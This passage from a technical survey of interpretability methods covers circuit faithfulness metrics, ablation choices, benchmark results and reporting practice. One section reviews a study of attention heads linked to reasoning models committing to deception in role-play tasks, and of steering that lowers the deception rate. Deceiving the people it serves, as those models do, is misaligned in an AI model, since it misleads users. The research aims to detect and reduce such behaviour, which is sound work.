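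Faithfulness also has no upper or lower limit, although it looks like a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) built circuits from learned features for two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence. For one kind, faithfulness was 3.48 in Pythia-70m and 0.23 in a Gemma model. For the other, the Gemma circuit reached only 0.07, probably because it left out many features that the model uses. Adding more features moved the values towards 1, but slowly and unevenly.

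### Faithfulness at every circuit size

*MIB* measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. It then computes two areas, where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

These are the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and circuit–model distance (CMD) from the earlier comparison of methods. The benchmark has two measures because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help with a task (CPR) and reproducing everything the model does on it (CMD).

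Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at every size up to half of the edges, and 1.5 at larger sizes. The CPR is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1$, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size. The CMD is 0.5, while a perfect match would give 0. In practice, the benchmark joins its ten measurements with straight lines. Half of the range of sizes lies between the last two, 50% and 100%, so the measurement at 50% strongly affects both scores.

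Circuit size must also be defined, because some methods select edges and others select whole components. *MIB* counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, and a neuron as a corresponding fraction of them, so selecting a head because one of its connections matters makes the circuit much larger. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it scored edges and 0.38 when it scored components.

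The benchmark also shows that measuring each edge's effect exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit. Exact patching of edges had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. In Qwen-2.5-0.5B its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.15 for edge attribution patching, which only estimates the same effects. The benchmark's developers also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and checked how often a circuit edge outranked an edge outside it. With exact patching, this happened 28% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 81% for the best method. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effects of patching edges separately can fail to predict the effect of patching them together.

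*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition built on this benchmark, reports that combining several methods helped, as did dropping components whose contributions were unstable.

### How the ablation changes the result

The test's result also depends on choices unrelated to which components are in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices, including what to ablate, what value to insert and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices.

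They then retested the IOI circuit, varying the procedure that had given 87%:

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert activations from a corrupted prompt instead of a mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only the specified ones | Lower |
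| Compute the mean from more corrupted prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but the test that best fits this description gives a median well over 100%, so on most prompts the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. If they had used that test, they might have added different edges to the circuit.

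The choice of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a Tracr program that outputs, at each position, the share of earlier characters that are "x". One edge in the compiled model carries only the token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Patching that edge from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so by this test the circuit doesn't need it. Zero ablation deletes the positions and makes the program fail, so by that test the circuit must include the edge.

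Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods on this program by comparing their results with the circuit required under zero ablation. The methods used activations from other prompts rather than zeros, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges and compared the results of all three with the circuit that matches the methods' own type of ablation. All three recovered it perfectly.

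The same choice arises for IOI, where zero ablation and mean ablation are both valid tests but define different tasks. Zero ablation also removes whatever makes the model predict a name at all, so a faithful circuit has to include that part. If the mean is taken over prompts that all call for a name, mean ablation preserves the tendency to predict one, and the circuit only has to pick the right name.

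### Prompts on which the behaviour is weak

Miller and colleagues also found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness varied enormously from prompt to prompt, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few.

Dividing by a small number can produce such values. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. The circuit's total of 3.5 is 85% of the model's total of 4.1. But averaging the separate ratios, 0.75 and 5, gives 2.88, because the second prompt dominates the average even though it has little effect on the ratio of the totals.

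Wu and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. They found a separate circuit for each prompt, so a high error $|1 - f|$ could not result from averaging over prompts. The error was low for most prompts from one template, but for one prompt it reached 20. It also did not fall steadily as the circuit for that prompt grew. It was 0.267 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit.

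The largest errors came from prompts on which the full model's metric barely changed between the corrupted and clean inputs. If the metric changes by 0.01 in the full model and by 0.21 in the circuit, the error is 20, although the changes differ by only 0.2. If the changes are 0.6 and 0.3, they differ by 0.3, but the error is only 0.5. Across prompts, weaker behaviour tended to come with a smaller raw difference between circuit and model but a larger $|1 - f|$.

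Small denominators explain only part of the variation between prompts. Wu and colleagues found that when the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the contributions of the top edges grow much more than those of the other edges. When the response is weak, the scores are spread more evenly, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges captures a smaller share of the total. Wu and colleagues call the variation largely benign. That seems right for the size of the errors, but their explanation implies that circuits do leave out proportionally more when the response is weak.

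The finding also doesn't rule out a problem with the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues report that scores for even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task is 3.56, so near-zero denominators are probably too rare to explain that spread.

### Tests for an ideal circuit

Instead of deciding how much faithfulness is enough, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ask whether a circuit departs detectably from an ideal one. They use three tests:

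- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to perform better than the other, within a tolerance.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full model did on it.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary edges. To find out how little an unnecessary edge matters, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove one of the added edges. They then compare this with the effect of removing each edge of the circuit.

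| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the circuits deliberately built into a model passed every test. For two of the trained circuits, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges with little loss.

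The equivalence test counts only how often the circuit does better than the model and how often it does worse, not by how much. A circuit that always does slightly worse than the model therefore fails, while one that is far too strong on half of the prompts and far too weak on the other half passes. Each test also starts from the assumption that the circuit is ideal, and the circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. A small set of prompts provides little evidence, so a pass means more when the sample is large.

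### Different circuits that pass the same test

Even perfect faithfulness may not identify a single circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions and checked every possible circuit in them. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits in this network computed XOR without error when isolated. For a given circuit, several assignments of logic gates to neurons also fitted the activations.

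Méloux and colleagues got the same result when they started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. Two different algorithms passed every intervention test, each at several places in the network. An exhaustive search has no sampling or estimation error, so the ambiguity comes from the criteria. In their later study of resampling, they suggest that the same ambiguity may be one reason circuits change between samples.

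The redundant heads from earlier sections show the problem on a small scale. If head A and head B can each produce the answer alone, a circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful. Shi and colleagues' tests don't resolve this. Even though we understand the mechanism, no circuit passes all three tests. A one-head circuit fails the independence test because the other head can still do the task. A circuit with both heads passes that test but fails minimality, since removing either one changes nothing.

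How much this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control the model could accept any explanation that lets them do so. But someone who claims that the model computes its answer in one particular way needs more evidence than a single faithful circuit. The networks in their study were tiny, and they did not count the alternatives in a language model, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

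### Comparison with random circuits and random networks

A circuit may score well in an ablation test only because it is large or the task is easy, so the test needs a comparison. Shi and colleagues compared each candidate with random circuits from the same model and found that the published circuits, even those that failed all three ideal tests, were far better than the random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a comparison with random networks instead. The name refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because it tested thousands of locations without correcting for chance. An interpretability method might likewise find a plausible circuit in a network that has learned nothing. To check, one runs the entire method again on $B$ networks with random weights and computes how well each resulting explanation fits its own network.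 If $n$ of them fit at least as well as the explanation of the trained model, then

$$p = \frac{n + 1}{B + 1}$$

If four of 99 random networks do as well as the trained one, $p = (4+1)/(99+1) = 0.05$. The random networks go through the same search, so $p$ accounts for the good circuits that a search over many will find by luck.

The paper concludes that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if all weights are random. This is true only in the sense that the test limits how often a random network would pass. But a random network is an easy baseline, as in the random-weight checks for token scores, and doing better than it shows only that the explanation depends on training. Faithfulness would also be a poor measure of fit here, because an untrained network's outputs barely differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the denominator would be close to zero.

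### Circuits for one task and circuits for every task

A stricter test is to compare the circuit with circuits for other tasks in the same trained model. A component may matter for addition only because the model needs it for everything, and neither faithfulness nor a random control would reveal this. Li and Subramani made this comparison on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B).

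They started from the shared circuits described in the previous section, which contain the components that make the top-10% list on at least half of a task's 1,000 prompts. They set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. The table gives three results for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks and for circuits made of neurons:

- Reuse is the share of a single prompt's list that belongs to the shared circuit.
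- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost compared with removing a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the original accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is removed, minus the average loss from removing another task's circuit.

| Circuit | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
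| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own, so the components that recur reliably are not specific to a task. The neuron circuits are much more specific. The pattern stayed the same when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their means on corrupted prompts instead of with zeros.

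The circuits' lack of task specificity is less surprising given what they contain. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's list for a single prompt has 24 components. On average, between 20 and 24 of these are MLP blocks, depending on the task, and the whole model has only 26 such blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the lists contain on average 17 to 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks should damage performance on nearly any task, whichever task was used to choose them. With so many MLP blocks in the lists, the random set for Gemma could not have contained equally many, although Li and Subramani meant to match the types of component. The result is strong evidence against treating such a list as a mechanism for one task, but weaker evidence about smaller circuits, such as the 26 IOI heads.

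Li and Subramani also looked at components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. Removing these usually hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. For addition, however, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition itself and by 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task was. These shared components look general-purpose, although the researchers did not analyse what the MLP blocks do.

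Overlap between two circuits isn't enough to show that they share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that IOI and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their heads in GPT-2 medium, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions.

The attribution method affects the circuits more than the task does. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP, whose scores agreed weakly in the first section, overlap with an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks have an index of 0.56.

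Learned features did not combine the advantages of both units. In Gemma 2 2B, the specificity gap averaged 28.3% of the original accuracy for feature circuits and 29.7% for neuron circuits. Reuse averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. The feature circuits were about a tenth as large, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

On IOI, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the template's wording, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. Keeping only the recurring features would therefore discard the ones that solve this task.

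They also consider whether specificity is the right goal. A model may learn a few general operations, such as retrieving a word from the context, and use them for many tasks. The shared components would then be worth studying, but not as an explanation of any single task. The experiments only cover models of up to four billion parameters and tasks with short answers, and larger models may have more clearly separated circuits.

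### From "important here" to "stored here"

Researchers often conclude from a high score that a component stores a fact or a skill, then test this by editing the component. For example, Meng and colleagues argued that certain MLP layers recall facts, based on causal tracing, the form of denoising with noisy embeddings described earlier. They then edited the weights of one such layer to change the facts the model recalled.

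Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two steps directly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that causal tracing results did not predict where an edit would work. They object to using a successful edit as confirmation because it doesn't show that edits work better where the tracing effect is larger, that the edit had to be made there, or that no other place would have been better.

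Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer never stored the original fact. Suppose an early layer retrieves "Paris" and raises its logit by 5. Editing any later layer so that it adds 10 to the logit for "Rome" on the same prompt changes the answer. Patching measures what an existing activation does when the rest of the model stays as it is, whereas whether an edit works depends on what new weights at that place could do. Hase and colleagues' result therefore undermines the use of causal tracing to choose where to edit, but it doesn't prove that tracing measured its own effect wrongly.

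Later findings partly explain the mismatch. Li and Subramani argue that if many tasks depend on the same MLP blocks, changing a block's weights to alter one fact may affect other behaviour. This fits a 2023 finding by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues that edits can be less specific than they seem. The argument applies less to methods that change only one direction in an activation.

Some evidence also supports using circuits to choose where to intervene. Wu and colleagues cite two later studies, one on mathematics and one on when models refuse requests, in which interventions based on circuits improved performance. They warn that the improvements may not carry over to prompts with unfamiliar wording. An improvement counts against Hase and colleagues' objection only if the same intervention does worse on components with low scores.

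## How to read and report a score

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover in the IOI task, has a score of 0.29. The conclusions that score supports depend on how the researchers obtained it. The table lists seven questions to ask of any published score, using this head as the example.

| Question | The score supports | This goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Which contrast? | "Changing the names to three unrelated ones changes something in head 9.9 that affects the answer." | "Head 9.9 matters whenever the model predicts a name." |
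| Which metric? | "Replacing the head's output lowers the logit difference by 0.29." | "The model needs this head to answer correctly." |
| Which unit? | "The head's output as a whole has this effect." | "The head stores the name 'Mary'." |
| Exact or estimated? | If exact: "We replaced the output and measured a drop of 0.29." If estimated: "The gradient predicts a drop of 0.29." | "Ablating the head lowers the metric by 0.29", when nobody ablated it |
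| Noising or denoising? | For noising: "While the rest of the model is intact, losing this output costs 0.29." | "The head contributes little." (Its denoising effect is 2.58.) |
| How averaged? | "The mean effect over 1,000 prompt pairs is 0.29." | "The head has this effect on every prompt." |
| Checked against what? | With no further test: "The head is a candidate for the circuit." | "The head is part of the mechanism." |

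The contrast between prompts often limits the conclusion more than a paper's summary suggests. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses the components that make the model answer with a country, because both prompts call for one.

The metric can also be something inside the model, such as how strongly a name mover attends to "Mary". A high score then means that the component controls this attention, but changing the attention may or may not change the answer.

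If a paper doesn't name the direction of patching, you can usually infer it from the prompt on which the gradient is computed. Li and Subramani, for example, compute the gradient for RelP on the corrupted prompt, so those scores estimate denoising effects. Their later tests remove components from the clean run, which is closer to noising.

Sarpong and Commey list causal claims made in applied papers, such as that a feature caused the prediction, or that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score. They say no standard method for scoring input features supports these claims without strong extra assumptions. Exact patching better supports the claim that a feature caused the prediction, because the researcher intervenes on the model. But the claim then applies only to the model and to that particular replacement. If the word "smoker" scores high in a medical prompt,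 for example, we learn nothing about what smoking does to people.

When two methods give different scores, one can first check that they score the same output and units, then that they use the same baseline and definition of absence, and then how large each method's approximation error is. For component scores, one can also check that both patch in the same direction. The methods really disagree only if all of this matches.

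### What a score near zero does not show

A score near zero means only that changing this component alone, with this contrast and in this direction, hardly moves the metric. Head 8.6, for instance, has a denoising effect close to zero on IOI but the largest noising effect of any head. An important component can score near zero for several reasons, each needing a different check.

| Possible reason | Check |
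|---|---|
| Another component can do the same job | Denoise the component, or replace both |
| The component works only together with others | Noise the component |
| It does the same thing on both prompts | Use a pair that differs in more respects |
| The gradient is flat, or direct and indirect effects cancel in the estimate | Patch the component exactly |
| It helps on some prompts or tokens and hurts on others | Look at the separate scores |
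| Many small units share the effect | Replace them as a group |

Small exact effects in both directions are stronger evidence that a component is irrelevant, but they don't prove it. Suppose a model answers correctly if A and B both work, or if C and D both work. Noising A changes nothing because C and D still produce the answer. Denoising A changes nothing because B is still corrupted. All four components score zero in both directions, and their effects appear only when you replace several at once.

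### Estimated scores in two robot models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studies π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In both, one network interprets the images and the instruction, and a transformer called the action expert generates the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi wanted to know which layers of the action expert respond to the instruction.

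They corrupted only the instruction, in five ways: using synonyms, using broader terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming objects absent from the scene, and removing the instruction entirely. The metric was the error between the model's predicted movement and the one in a recorded demonstration. They denoised the output of each layer's attention block, took the gradient from the corrupted run, and combined the results from 10,000 sampled moments in ten tasks. They then patched some of the layers exactly.

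In GR00T, the estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects and a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. The reported p-values imply about 100 comparisons for GR00T and 60 for π0.5, so small samples are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The most serious errors in π0.5 were estimates with the wrong sign. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were slightly positive (0.0002 to 0.0013), while exact patching gave clearly negative effects, down to about −0.35. Excluding the wrong-sign estimates raises the rank correlation only to 0.251, which is still not statistically significant, and the Pearson correlation stays below 0.1.

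The paper is also inconsistent about what a negative score means. The metric is an error, and the score is the error after restoring a clean activation minus the error in the corrupted run. A negative score should therefore mean that the clean activation helped, as one would expect in a layer that uses the instruction. The main figure's caption matches this reading. But in discussing negative scores in late layers, Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the corruption sometimes brought the model closer to the demonstration, perhaps through self-repair. Switching between the two readings doesn't change which layers have the largest scores, but it reverses which ones help.

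For GR00T, the results support using the estimates to find the layers, mostly early ones, through which a changed instruction affects the movement. They don't show that the estimated sizes are right, since estimates that were all half as large as the exact effects would still have a correlation of 1 with them. For π0.5, we can learn little from the estimates about the layers that nobody patched exactly. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the estimates were too small for most of the π0.5 layers they tested, so the larger estimates in GR00T don't justify their conclusion that it is more sensitive to language than π0.5.

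Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their experiments show where language influences the robot's movement, but not whether the model interprets the language correctly, so the title's question about understanding remains open. The error is measured against the original demonstration, so it grows if the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the model obeys, but also if the change merely confuses the model. They suggest letting the robot carry out whole tasks, or comparing its movements with ones that fit the changed instruction.

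### Heads for "deceptive commitment"

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for attention heads involved in deception in four models that write out their reasoning. The models played roles in which deception is useful, such as bluffing at cards or selling a car with hidden defects, but no prompt told them to deceive. At selected points in the reasoning, the researchers sampled 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. They call a sentence a deceptive commitment if adding it raises this share by more than 30 percentage points.

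The contrast is between that sentence and an honest continuation from the same point. Each head's score is

$$A = \sum_j \big(z^H_j - z^D_j\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z^D_j}$$

where $z^D_j$ and $z^H_j$ are the head's outputs at token $j$ of the deceptive and the honest text. The metric $m$ is the average negative log probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens, so a positive score predicts that the honest output would make the sentence less likely.

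Summing over tokens makes sense here because the researchers later replaced the heads' outputs across the whole sentence, and the sum is the linear estimate of that replacement's effect. But a head with large effects at individual tokens can still score low if those effects cancel. The gradient comes only from the deceptive text, so saturation in later layers on that text can also give an important head a low score. Taking gradients at several points between the two texts would show how much the ranking depends on where the gradient is taken.

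Merrill and Srivastava patched the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on heads until the patch at least halved the sentence's probability per token in the card game. This gave sets of 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. They then tested the same sets in the other environments, and the table shows how much each intervention lowered the sentence's probability per token there. They report no exact effects for single heads.

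| Model | Selected heads, honest outputs | Selected heads, outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences | Selected heads, pushed toward deception | Random heads, honest outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 52.8% | 18.7% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 48.2% | 20.6% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 30.7% | 21.0% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.3% | 69.1% | 50.6% | 28.8% |

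The selected heads matter far more than random ones in every model, so the ranking found heads that affect these sentences. It is less certain that these heads carry anything specific to deception. The metric is the probability of one exact deceptive sentence, which many kinds of disturbance can lower. In GPT-OSS-20B, outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences lowered this probability almost as much as outputs from honest ones, and even pushing the heads toward deception halved it.

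A useful control would be a different deceptive sentence sampled from the same point in the reasoning. If the heads' outputs from that sentence lowered the probability as much as their outputs from honest sentences, the heads would probably be carrying information about the sentence's wording rather than the decision to deceive. Merrill and Srivastava's four controls don't include this one.

They also tested behaviour in R1-Distill Qwen-7B at ten points per environment where deception was likely. Adding the average difference between honest and deceptive outputs to the selected heads, for only the first 50 tokens, reduced the deception rate from 63.0% to 51.9%. This is better evidence about deception than a sentence's probability, but it covers one model and few starting points.

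The results support the claim that replacing these heads' outputs with honest ones makes the committing sentence less likely, even in environments that weren't used to select the heads. They don't establish that these heads are the model's deception circuit, because we don't know how much each head matters, which heads the estimates missed, or whether the same heads are involved in honest decisions. Sudden commitments also appeared in only 16.0% of deceptive traces from GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 58.2% from R1-Distill Qwen-7B. And in an environment where the model guides someone through a maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it's an honest mistake.

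### An order of work

Wulff and Cangelosi checked single layers exactly but didn't test groups, whereas Merrill and Srivastava tested groups but not single heads. Someone producing scores can do both in this order:

1. Choose the prompt pairs, the metric and the direction of patching before looking at any scores.
2. Screen all components with a fast estimate. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the residual stream at each layer, before moving to smaller ones.
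3. Flag estimates that may be badly wrong, for instance with the reliability score.
4. Patch the largest and the flagged components exactly, along with a random sample of the rest.
5. Test the selected components together, and compare them with random sets and with circuits for other tasks.
6. Resample the prompts, then repeat the analysis on new templates.
7. Report the choices and the failed checks along with the scores.

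Steps 2 to 4 extend the "Screen–Flag–Fix" procedure of *When Attribution Patching Lies*, which corrects flagged estimates for curvature. The reliability score divides by the estimate, so it needs care when the estimate is near zero. If the estimate is 0.001, a curvature term of 0.002 gives a score of 2 and a term of 0.5 gives 500. Both exceed the usual threshold of 0.3, but only in the second case could the true effect be large. For components with estimates near zero, the paper recommends checking the absolute size of the possible error. The paper's bound on the error left after correction is useful but doesn't always hold in practice. It held for 82% of the component–prompt pairs tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

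Small errors also add up. If the threshold is 0.3 and the absolute values of the unflagged estimates sum to 10, curvature alone could make their total wrong by up to 3. Even a correct total would only be the sum of separate effects, so step 5 is necessary.

The random sample in step 4 can be small. Zhang and colleagues got most of the benefit of their correction from a representative sample of 32 or 64 components per layer. For averages over many prompts, they found that averaging exact measurements directly gave 5.8 to 14.9 times the error of using them to correct the estimates.

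For step 5, a report should give the circuit's size along with its faithfulness. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. For step 7, they suggest a table with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each metric, so that readers can see where the metrics give conflicting results.

### Comparison with a published checklist

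Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using attribution scores should report. Their checklist covers only scores for input features, but most of it also applies to scores for a model's internal components.

| Reading question | Closest items in the checklist |
|---|---|
| Contrast | The baseline, and what the absence of a feature means |
| Metric | The model and the output number |
| Unit | How the study defines and groups features, and whether it shows signed, absolute or normalized scores |
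| Exact or estimated | The path or sampling scheme, the approximation error and the random seeds |
| Noising or denoising | None |
| Averaging | Whether scores are for one input or many |
| Checks | A random-weight or shuffled-label test, a faithfulness measure and a stability measure |

The other two items are the method's mathematical properties, such as completeness, and the known failure modes that may apply. Both are worth reporting for components too. An entry can be brief. In one example, for integrated gradients on an image classifier, Sarpong and Commey report 200 steps and an error of under 1% relative to 2,000 steps.

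For component scores, the checklist also needs to include the direction of patching, the token positions, the result of replacing the top components together, and a comparison with other tasks. It covers whether scores are signed but not what a positive sign means, and Wulff and Cangelosi's paper is inconsistent on that point. It requires only one faithfulness measure, although Sarpong and Commey themselves warn that such measures often disagree and that none is authoritative.

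A report on head 9.9 could begin: "In GPT-2 small, we used exact patching on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs whose corrupted versions contain three unrelated names. Replacing the head's output in the clean run lowers the mean logit difference by 0.294, and restoring it in the corrupted run raises the difference by 2.575." It would then give the token positions, the spread across prompts and the results on other templates.
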